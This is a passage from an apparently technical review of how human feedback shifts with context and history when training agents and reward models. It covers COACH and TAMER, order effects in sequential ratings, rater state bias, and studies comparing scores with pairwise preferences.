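MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to teach it first to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

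Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. It stays, and the trainer gives it a reward of 1, which is positive but lower than predicted. If the algorithm moves its prediction halfway towards the new value, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, and moving forward now has the higher predicted feedback. A trainer who gives less praise as the robot improves can therefore undo the training.

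The researchers also compared three algorithms in a simulated grid, with 99 runs for each combination of algorithm and feedback. When the feedback equalled the advantage, TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs, and in each of those it timed out on all 100 attempts at the task. COACH, the algorithm they had designed for such feedback, did best. When the feedback depended only on whether each action was correct, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. TAMER's failures in the grid may not have the same cause as the robot's, because the published update rule for the simplified TAMER used there adds up feedback instead of moving a prediction towards it.

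On the real robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH expects. The demonstrations show what happens if feedback is relative to current behaviour, but not how often ordinary trainers give such feedback.

### Feedback as an estimate of advantage

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's feedback f to adjust the policy directly. In its basic form, the change in the policy's parameters θ after each action is

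Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, α sets the size of the step, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. A small reward for staying still would therefore strengthen that behaviour.

Dividing by π(s, a) stops frequent actions from dominating just because they occur more often. It also makes the method less sensitive to changes in the trainer's standard. Suppose the trainer subtracts an amount v(s) from the feedback on every action in a situation. Averaged over the actions the learner might choose, the update changes by −α v(s) times the sum of ∇π(s, a) over all actions. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the average update stays the same.

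COACH should therefore move in the right direction on average even if trainers demand more than the learner's current average, as the steady group seems to have done. But this holds only if their standard shifts equally for all actions in a situation and the learner chooses among those actions at random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) report that COACH and their extension of it both took the most probable action each time, because random behaviour is hard for a trainer to follow.

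Their extension, Deep COACH, also reuses old feedback, which the trainer gave when the learner had a different policy. To correct for this, it multiplies each old update by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time of the feedback. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the factor is 3. This accounts for how often the learner now takes the action, but not for the trainer's higher standard, so early praise for an action that has become more likely gets more weight even though the trainer would now praise it less.

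In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) describe a different flaw in COACH. It ignores the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. In their example, a learner can go right for an immediate reward of 10, or left for 4 now and 10 a step later. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is 0.5 and going left is worth only 9.

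Shah and colleagues' repaired version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t. It also gives full credit to all earlier actions in the same attempt, whereas in COACH that credit fades. They prove that E-COACH converges when feedback is the immediate reward, the advantage, or a signal that the action matched the trainer's intended policy. In their abstract, they report that the original COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three. But when they analyze advantage feedback, they accept the original argument that COACH should converge, so their criticism applies more clearly to the other two types.

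The repair corrects how the algorithm weighs present and future, but its guarantees depend on trainers following one of the three schemes exactly. The dog's trainers apparently did not. If they had given immediate rewards or policy signals, their feedback would have been the same in all three groups. If they had given the advantage, feedback in the steady group would have been about 0.

### A changed standard or a way of teaching

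The results of the dog experiment have at least two possible explanations. Participants who had watched a dog trample the green squares may have judged the detour to be better than the other groups did. Or all three groups may have judged it equally mediocre, and those who had seen the trampling may have rewarded it to encourage the dog to keep changing.

Professional animal trainers learn to reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement and to stop once the animal can do better, MacGlashan and colleagues explain. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two virtual animal-training experiments in which people's feedback was better explained as a comment on the action than as a reward for the learner to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue for a similar view in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. People who use feedback to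 communicate have a reason to base it on what the learner still needs to hear.

The steady group's disapproval fits this reading slightly better. Participants who had simply become used to the detour should have felt neutral about it, while a teacher who had seen the same mistake on three walks might well become stricter. But the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly, and this explanation was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than a prediction made beforehand.

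The experiment can't settle the question, because it recorded only the feedback. Participants also judged the first step before they had seen the rest of the walk, so they may have differed in where they expected the dog to go. Another group could have watched the same walks and rated the detour's quality, knowing that no dog would receive the ratings. If the ratings still differed between histories, the differences would reflect a changed standard, but if they didn't, teaching would be the better explanation.

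The answer affects how far the finding extends to reward models for language models. Someone scoring stored answers may have no learner in mind, and so no reason to encourage one, but a changed standard could still affect their scores. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the experiment as evidence that trainers reward improvement over the learner's current competence, but does not treat this as established for other kinds of signal.

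Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed feedback from longer training sessions, in which 50 people each guided game-playing agents for 5 or 10 minutes per game. People often gave nearly identical behaviour very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting expectations, but inattention could also explain it.

Ji and Chen's remedy was to compare scores only within windows of ten consecutive items, about five seconds of play, and train on the resulting preferences. This worked better than training on the raw scores in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, but slightly worse in one game when it came from all 50 people. Performance fell when they removed the windows. This is better evidence of drift than the scatter is, because purely random errors would affect distant comparisons as much as nearby ones.

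### Rating classes that change during training

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method for robot control in which the rating scale is meant to change with the learner. R4 starts with narrow classes for poor behaviour, since a beginner produces little else. Later it merges these into broader classes, and it adds a new class when behaviour falls outside the existing range.

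R4 can do this because it uses only the order of the classes. At each training step it takes one example from each class, ranks the examples by the reward model's predicted totals, and compares the ranks with the classes. If examples from classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3, or about 0.67. The loss is zero when the order is right, however far apart the predicted totals are.

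This avoids one reason ratings can fail to distinguish a later system from an earlier one, because better behaviour can go into a higher class instead of sharing the old top score. However, the older ratings can lose detail. In one simulated walking task, behaviours with true scores of 5, 15 and 25 began in three separate classes and ended up in one. R4 still learned that all three were worse than later successes, but the merged ratings no longer showed how the three ranked against each other. That may matter little once the robot has stopped producing such behaviour.

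Changing the classes does not correct a rating that someone gave by an earlier standard. If a trainer calls the detour "good" early on and later calls a slightly shorter route "okay", R4 will learn to rank the detour above the shorter route. Kharyal and colleagues assume that the person has one fixed reward function and that everything in a higher class is better than everything in a lower one. Their analysis of noisy ratings relaxes this but still requires better behaviour to get higher ratings on average, which may not hold if the trainer's standard rises.

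Their experiments did not test this problem. In the tests where the robot learned as the ratings came in, a simulated teacher assigned classes using fixed thresholds on the true score. In a separate study, eight people rated stored clips rather than a robot that improved as they rated it. They chose their own number of classes and added lower ones if a worse clip appeared. Robots trained on these ratings did better with R4 than with an earlier method that uses fixed class boundaries, averaging 1,410 points against 724 on a hopping task.

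## Rating sessions: how first and previous items change later scores

Early in a session, raters have seen only a few items to base a standard on. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) asked how few items people need to set up rating categories. They ran a computer simulation and then two experiments in which people sorted numbers and shapes.

### About ten items for five categories

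The simulation sorted 30 random values into five categories using simple rules. One rule treated the first five values as typical examples of the categories and assigned each later value to the category of the nearest example. Another used the first four values as boundaries between categories. The last set the centres of the top and bottom categories at the highest and lowest of the first 5, 10 or 20 values and spaced the other three centres evenly between them.

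Zhang and colleagues ran each rule 5,000 times on flat, bell-shaped and skewed distributions. They measured how much the number of values in each category differed from the expected number, and compared this error with that of a sorter given the correct category positions in advance. Using the first five values as examples gave nearly double the sorter's error, and using the highest and lowest of ten values gave about 50% more than the sorter's. Using four boundaries gave the largest error.

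Going from 10 values to 20 helped only slightly. One reason is that n values drawn from a flat distribution cover (n − 1)/(n + 1) of its range on average, which is 67% for 5 values, 82% for 10 and 90% for 20. But the comparison also favoured 10, because Zhang and colleagues used the ten-value version of the rule to set the expected category sizes, then judged the twenty-value version against them. A longer warm-up may therefore help more than the simulation suggests.

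In the first experiment with people, 27 participants sorted nine blocks of 30 numbers into categories, one number at a time. The range and distribution changed between blocks, and the screen displayed each category's average and count. In the second, 26 participants did the same with arcs of a circle, which can't exceed 360 degrees.

Few people followed the simulated rules. After five numbers, at least one category was still empty in 234 of the 243 blocks, and the end categories were empty more often than the middle ones. People seem to have saved the end categories for more extreme numbers. By the end, only 19 blocks still had an empty category.

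Zhang and colleagues argue that early categories persisted, because the number of items in each category after 5 or 10 trials correlated with the number after 30. But the later totals include the earlier items, so the counts after m and n trials would have a correlation of √(m/n) even if every placement were independent of the others.

| Totals compared | Numbers, range over five categories | Arcs, range over five categories | Expected from the overlap alone |
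| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 5 and 10 items | 0.72–0.83 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.71 |
| After 10 and 30 items | 0.54–0.80 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.58 |
| After 5 and 30 items | 0.38–0.62 | 0.62–0.76 | 0.41 |

Some of the correlations for numbers are no higher than the overlap would produce. The correlations for arcs are clearly higher, but some blocks contained mostly large arcs, which would fill the upper categories throughout the block even if no rater kept to an early scheme. The average values in each category are better evidence of early stability because they were generally similar after 5, 10 and 30 items, although these averages overlap too.

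The paper concludes that people need about ten random items to form five usable categories. Ten warm-up items seem like a sensible starting point for a rating project, but the experiments don't show that ten are enough for accurate ratings, because there were no correct answers, the items varied in only one respect, and the displayed averages gave people more help than raters usually get. A developer can also choose the warm-up items rather than draw them at random. One very good and one very bad answer cover the range immediately, as the endpoints did in Birnbaum and Rouvere's warm-up.

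A warm-up of only weak answers could distort later scores if raters carry its standard into the main task. Zhang and colleagues suspect some carry-over between their blocks, even though they told participants each time that the distribution would change. When numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 40, participants initially put too many in the upper categories, and when the range was 0 to 1,000, they initially put too many in the lower ones. The direction is puzzling because 30 should look small to someone who has just sorted numbers in the hundreds.

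### Cautious scores at the start

Raters who expect more extreme items later have a reason to give the first ones middling scores. Wang and Pananjady (2022) tested this in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* by showing 240 online workers five circles, one at a time. Workers estimated each circle's place in the whole set, from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%, and could not go back. They earned more for accurate answers. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest got somewhat higher scores.

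In another experiment, 50 workers each rated ten circles. One group saw five small circles and then five large ones, and the other saw the same five large circles twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the large circles in the second half averaged 8.99 after the small ones and 6.78 after the large ones.

Most of this difference follows from the instructions, which asked for a position in the whole set. Perfectly accurate answers would have averaged 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. A better sign of bias is that the second group gave the large circles 7.94 on average the first time and 6.78 the second time, although the correct answers hadn't changed. These workers apparently assumed at first that smaller circles would follow, and lowered their scores when none did.

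### Pushed away or pulled towards

The previous item can affect a score in two opposite ways. Contrast pushes the score away from the previous item's, so a decent answer looks better after a terrible one. Assimilation pulls the score towards the previous item's, which can happen when the rater starts from the last number they gave and doesn't adjust it enough.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both in existing data from online workers. They fitted the model

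score = β₀ + β₁ × (worker's previous score) + β₂ × (benchmark score) + error

where the benchmark is an expert's score or, for translations, the average of at least 15 workers. If the previous item has no influence, β₁ is zero. Assimilation makes it positive and contrast makes it negative. For yes-or-no tasks they used the equivalent model for the log-odds of a "yes". The figures here are for the workers they classed as good.

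| Task | Type of answer | β₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Yes or no | −0.169 |
| Which of two events came first? | One of two | −0.567 |
| Emotion in news headlines | 0 to 100, or −100 to 100 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Adequacy of a translation | 0 to 100 | +0.030 |

The effect on the event task is large. If a worker would otherwise have an even chance of giving a certain answer, a coefficient of −0.567 lowers that chance to about 36% when they have just given the same answer. However, when Mathur and colleagues included all workers, the coefficient was positive but not significant, perhaps because some workers gave the same answer every time. A negative coefficient in a two-answer task may also reflect the gambler's fallacy, where people feel that a "no" is due after several "yes" answers, rather than a change in how the next item looked to them.

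The translation data are closer to ratings of language-model answers. Workers judged how well a translation preserved the meaning, in batches of 100 sentences. Good workers' scores showed slight assimilation. The coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last, possibly because practice made their use of the scale more consistent. For workers who had failed the quality checks, the coefficient was 0.192 overall and did not decline over the batch.

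In a simpler comparison, translations scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 after averaging scores from 15 workers, because they all saw each batch in the same order.

These two estimates don't agree well. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds average about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of about 0.07. The larger gap comes from raw averages and may be too high, because better translations may have followed high-scoring ones by chance. The coefficient may be too low, because the benchmark came from workers who had seen the same order and so contained any bias they shared. The true effect could lie between the two.

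One annotator reported what may have been a contrast effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and two of them re-scored 250 texts four months later. One of the two then explained that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

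Each annotator's new scores correlated with their own original scores at only 0.579 and 0.419, so something other than the texts affected the scores. But 220 of the 250 texts were selected because their original scores disagreed strongly. This made unusual original scores more likely, so some change was almost certain. Gailit and colleagues did not test whether the preceding texts predicted the changes.

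Ratings can contrast with the session as a whole while the last item has a different effect. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* (Ren, Wang and Zhang, 2018), 64 students estimated the percentage of black or white dots in hundreds of images. Their estimates were higher overall when low percentages were common. A reference point that moved a little towards each new image explained part of this effect, and it gave recent images more weight than old ones. The previous trial also had a separate effect, whose size depended on how far apart the percentages in the current and previous images were. A single coefficient for the previous item, such as β₁, can miss both the slow drift of the reference point and this dependence on distance.

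### What random order can fix

Suppose a rater adds to each score b times the number of points by which the previous item was better than average. With b = 0.2, an answer gains 0.4 points if the one before it was 2 points better than average. In a random order, good and bad items are about equally likely to come before any given answer, so the expected gain is close to zero.

The gain in any one session is usually not zero. If the items' values have a standard deviation of 1.5, the previous item adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. Averaging nine raters' scores reduces this to 0.3/√9 = 0.1 points if each rater gets a separate random order, but it stays at 0.3 if they all get the same random order, because the same item precedes the answer every time. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for every worker.

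Random ordering helps less when only one or two people rate an answer. Wang and Pananjady make this point about competitions, where a random order may be fair beforehand but the judges see the performers in only one order. A reward model can average out such errors over many answers if the order is unrelated to their content, but it needs more data. If β₁ is as small as 0.03, it needs only slightly more, because the previous score accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance in ratings.

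Order also matters within a pair when a rater scores one answer after the other. Contrast would widen the gap between the two scores, while assimilation would narrow it. Order effects are hard to avoid with spoken answers because people have to hear them in sequence. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports recency effects in judgements of audio answers, meaning that what people heard last has extra influence. It recommends balancing the order across raters and collecting continuous ratings instead of yes-or-no ones.

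Shuffling the answers in a session changes their order but not their overall quality. If they are all weak, the rater's standard can settle at the same low level whatever the order. A developer who wants comparable scores from weak and strong systems has to mix their answers within sessions, randomizing which answers each rater sees as well as their order.

### Removing the influence of recent items

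Another approach is to leave the session as it is and correct the scores afterwards. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, treat a series of ratings as a distorted record of the rater's internal impressions. They assume that recent experience distorts ratings regularly enough for a model to learn the distortion and reverse it.

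A simplified linear model can correct a rating for the influence of the previous one. Suppose ratings average 4 and each one includes 0.1 times the amount by which the previous rating exceeded 4. A rating of 5 that follows a 7 then includes 0.3 points of assimilation, so the corrected rating is 4.7. Mozer and colleagues used a more flexible model, a conditional random field, which estimates all the impressions in a series together. They restricted its form using psychological theories of relative judgement.

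The data came from two experiments in which people estimated lengths, so the researchers knew the correct lengths. The correction reduced the error in people's estimates by more than 20%. Nobody knows the correct score for a language-model answer, so a developer would have to estimate the influence of previous items another way, such as by having several people rate the same answers in different random orders. Lengths also differ in only one respect, and the influence of one answer on the next may depend on what the two answers have in common.

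### Reconstructing a ranking from sequential scores

Wang and Pananjady's correction starts from an explicit model of how a rater's scale develops. When item t arrives, the rater finds its rank r among the t items seen so far, counting from the worst, and gives the score

y = r / (t + 1) + random error

The first item gets about 0.5 whatever its quality, because there is nothing to compare it with. This way of rating is sensible because, if every order is equally likely, r / (t + 1) is the estimate of the item's final place in the full set with the lowest expected squared error, where r is the item's rank among the t items rated so far, including itself. The scores can still put items in the wrong order, even without random error, as in this sequence of five.

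| Position | True rank among all five | Rank so far | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

Raters can score the last item lower than the first even when the last is better. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers a series of circles in which the last was larger than the first. At the end, 25 workers correctly remembered that the last circle was larger, but 16 of them had not scored it higher. Poor memory therefore doesn't fully explain the error.

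The correction reverses the formula by multiplying each score by t + 1, rounding to the nearest possible rank, and inserting the item at that rank in a growing list. For the last circle, 0.33 × 6 is about 2, so it goes second from the bottom, above the first circle. Without random error, this always recovers the true order.

Random error makes some later insertions wrong. If the error never exceeds 0.05, the first eight insertions are correct, because neighbouring scores are far apart when the list is short. Wang and Pananjady prove that for items in random order, the average error in the final ranking is at most proportional to the size of the random error, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ranking by the raw scores leaves the first item badly misplaced on average, even with very little random error. In simulations and on their workers' ratings of circles,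 the correction often did better than the raw scores.

In the model, raters start with no expectations, but the workers gave larger circles higher scores even in first position. An extended version represents residual context as n₀ imaginary earlier items and divides by n₀ + t + 1. With n₀ = 20, the divisor for the first item is 22 instead of 2, so its score can range from near 0 to near 1. Correcting the scores requires an estimate of n₀. An experienced rater has a larger n₀, which makes the correction weaker.

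For reward-model data, the larger problem is that the correction uses only ranks within a session. It can improve the ranking within each session but cannot show which session had better answers. It also does not account for the range effects found in the salary experiments. People who rate AI answers may also rely less on rank than the workers did, because they often get a written description of each score, whereas the workers had to estimate positions in a set.

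### Changes in the rater

Earlier work can also affect later judgements by changing the rater. Someone who has spent a day reading about abuse and suicide may judge an emotional reply differently from someone who has spent it reading recipes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a framework for auditing this possibility. It defines a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition caused by the work or its surroundings. The shift becomes a rater state confound when it affects the recorded preference, and correlated rater state bias when raters who share conditions are affected together.

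Their model is a mixture. Let p₀ be the usual probability that raters prefer answer A, f the share of judgements made in the altered state, and δ the change in probability that this state causes. The observed probability is

p = p₀ + fδ

If a fifth of judgements come from distressed raters, and distress raises the probability of choosing A by 0.15, a preference of 0.50 becomes 0.53. A Bradley-Terry model then gives A a lead of about 0.12 points instead of none. Training the language model can magnify this lead, depending on how strongly the penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

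Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but would not bring it back to 0.50. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because correlated ratings provide less information than the same number of independent ones. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample provides about as much information as 48 independent raters would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration.

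The audit would give a model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and how often its answers validate the user's feelings before offering advice. The prediction is that distressed raters favour immediate, unconditional validation, and that models trained on their choices will provide more of it on distressing topics.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan, but it analyses no real preference data and does not show that the bias exists. A positive result could also have other causes, such as a developer deliberately choosing a warm style. The proposed pilot would give especially indirect evidence about human raters, because it compares versions of a model whose new preference labels came from GPT-4o.

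A direct test would need records of what each rater saw and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating session length from timestamps, calculating the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work, and checking whether preferences change with either. Developers could use the same records to look for ordinary contrast and assimilation. To separate these effects from those of distress, they could compare raters who had recently judged equally good answers on topics that differed in how upsetting they were.

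## Scores and comparisons collected for the same language-model answers

If a score depends on the other answers in the set, developers could ask raters to choose between answers instead of scoring them. Choosing between two answers cancels any shift that would raise or lower both scores equally. But seeing the second answer may change what the rater notices about the first. Researchers have tried both formats on the same material several times since 2018, with conflicting results.

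In most of these studies, raters see one answer at a time when scoring and two when choosing, so a difference between the formats could come from seeing a second answer or from choosing instead of scoring. To isolate the effect of context, an experimenter would have people score the same answers on the same scale, once alone and once side by side, and would repeat one condition to measure how much scores change by chance. None of the main studies ran this complete design, although one came close.

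### Translations judged alone and in pairs

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested the common belief that people judge more reliably when they compare. The study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English that were similar in length but differed in quality on an automatic measure. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen students saw both translations of a sentence together and chose the better one or stated no preference.

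The study's main figures for agreement between raters are 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures come from a selected group of raters.

| Judgements included | Scores | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, scores standardised | 0.28 | |
| Most self-consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
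| Most contested items removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |

To standardise a score, the researchers subtracted the rater's average and divided by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. This removes differences in severity between raters, and the last two figures for scores include this step. To find the self-consistent raters, the researchers had everyone judge some items twice, then dropped people whose two sets of answers agreed too little. The cut-off was 0.49 for scores and 0.66 for comparisons.

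The advantage of scores therefore depends on which judgements the researchers kept. The two formats are level in the raw data, and comparisons are slightly ahead when contested items are removed instead of raters. People who made comparisons also agreed more with their own earlier judgements than people who gave scores (0.51 against 0.40), though the difference was not significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that the common belief is false for translation. It attributes the 0.39 to removing contested items, but the original table gives that figure for removing raters. The full results support the weaker conclusion that comparisons were no more reliable than scores.

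All of these figures measure noise and rater severity. The scoring sessions drew on the same shuffled pool of translations, so standardising the scores did little harm. If one student had scored only the weaker system's output, standardising would have erased a real difference in quality. The study did not vary which other translations appeared alongside a given one, so it cannot show whether they affected its score.

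### Reward models trained on each kind of judgement

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the scores with squared error and another on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested how well each model's ranking of new translations matched the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human one. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the rank correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on scores and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Keeping only the self-consistent raters raised the first to 0.23 and left the second at 0.13.

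The researchers link the better result to the reliability of standardised scores. But they also trained both kinds of model on simulated feedback, calculated from an automatic metric without human raters, and the gap was slightly larger, at 0.26 against 0.13. Unreliable raters can't explain that gap. The simulated choices had a different disadvantage, because the metric runs from 0 to 1 and even the largest possible difference gave the better translation only a 73% chance of being chosen. The amount of data may also matter, since 800 scores contain more information than 400 choices.

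When the researchers used these reward models to train a translation system, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on human scores and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Both reward models had also learned from about 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which supplied roughly four out of five training batches, so the human judgements had only a limited influence on either result.

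### Isolated scores turned into preferences

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked how often scores and pairwise comparisons lead to different winners. Thirteen crowd workers scored 1,000 answers from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following language model, one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same answers in 500 pairs and chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each answer or pair. They then counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner and equal scores as a tie.

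| Preference from scores | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs and different results for 59.4%. Most of the differences were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats had opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs with a winner in both.

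Some of this disagreement would occur even if the format made no difference, because people disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues checked how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same half credit to the table gives 63.1%, so scores and comparisons matched about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. The two percentages are not quite equivalent, because the table compares the verdicts of two groups, which should be more stable than an individual's. The format could therefore still have a real effect, but a much smaller one than one would infer from the 59.4%.

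A follow-up test comes closest to isolating the effect of context. Raters again scored answers from 1 to 7, and the main planned difference was that they now saw both answers in a pair while scoring them. The resulting preferences differed from those based on isolated scores for 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see both answers. But they did not collect a second round of isolated scores, so it is unclear how many of these disagreements would have appeared anyway.

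The pairs on which the formats disagreed were also harder to judge. The two answers' isolated scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. Random error and a small context effect could both explain this, since each would change the winner most often when two answers are close.

### Repeating the same choice three days later

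*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, provides the missing baseline for side-by-side comparisons by measuring how often people contradict themselves when nothing on the screen has changed. Participants saw two answers to one of their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They chose between them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

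Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if close pairs are harder to judge. A repeat judgment of "about the same" counted as a change, so participants may have reversed their preference in fewer than 32% of cases.

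If ties are left out, a rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats. In a Bradley-Terry model, an 80% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4 points. A single choice is therefore useful evidence of what a rater prefers, but the same rater may well choose differently next time. These pairs should have been easier to judge than most, because the researchers selected pairs that differed substantially.

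The two answers were the same on both occasions, so the on-screen context can't account for the changes. Random error is the obvious explanation. The participants' residual context could also have shifted a little over three days, or they may have wanted something different from the answer. Whatever the cause, a study that finds that scores and choices disagree in a third of clear cases needs to show that repeated choices would have disagreed less often.

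### Evaluations that favour their own format

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of feedback, using judgements from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human judgements. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and a reward model selected the best. Human judges then evaluated the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When judges compared answers directly, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time. Using the model trained on scores to select answers raised this to 39.2%, and using the model trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When judges scored each answer alone and the higher score won, the gains over unselected answers were 5 points for the model trained on scores and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons. The model trained on scores was therefore ahead by 0.7 points, but this is effectively a tie because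 it amounts to about four prompts out of 553.

The reversal was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In the results below, the reward model was RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model.

| Reward model's training data | Win rate judged by comparisons | Win rate judged by scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Scores, with squared error | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Scores turned into pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss | 45.0% | 46.0% |

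The models in the first and last rows both use the Bradley-Terry loss, yet each still did better under the format that had produced its training data, so the loss alone doesn't explain the reversal. A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 supplied both the training feedback and the verdicts, so each reward model had learned what GPT-3.5 favours in that format. Context may be part of this, since GPT-3.5 saw the other answer only when making comparisons. Developers who evaluate models by comparisons alone risk giving an unfair advantage to those trained on comparisons.

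### Scores and choices from the same sitting

HelpSteer2-Preference is a better test of how scoring differs from choosing, because raters did both in the same context. They scored both answers to a prompt and then chose between them, so their scores were already comparative, unlike those in the translation and Alpaca studies, where raters scored each output in isolation.

The two formats agreed closely here. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But Wang and colleagues averaged several raters' judgements after removing outliers, and people who have just scored one answer higher have an obvious reason to choose it, so the correlation does not show that scores given in isolation would have predicted the choices equally well.

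When raters compared two answers with the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale cannot record small differences, which probably also explains many of the ties in the scores that Bansal and colleagues collected.

Wang and colleagues also combined the two methods, training a model first on the helpfulness scores and then on the preferences. The table below gives accuracies on RewardBench, and its first two rows show the best result for each method alone.

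| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Squared error on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Squared error, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Squared error, then Bradley-Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Squared error, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with the final change in weights extrapolated | 94.1 |

For the last row, they extrapolated the second stage's changes to the model's weights beyond the point where training had stopped. The best version of each format did about equally well, since chance could easily produce a 0.3-point difference on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks. Combining the formats raised the score by 0.7 points, or 1.1 with the extrapolation, but only when the second stage gave more weight to strong preferences.

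Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the ratings matters less than whether training uses all the information in them. This seems right when raters have both answers in view, but we can infer little from it about scores from different sittings. In early experiments, they also trained Bradley-Terry models on preferences derived from the scores, with disappointing results. They suspect that raters who score answers have different expectations from raters who rank them.

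### Lawyers with a checklist

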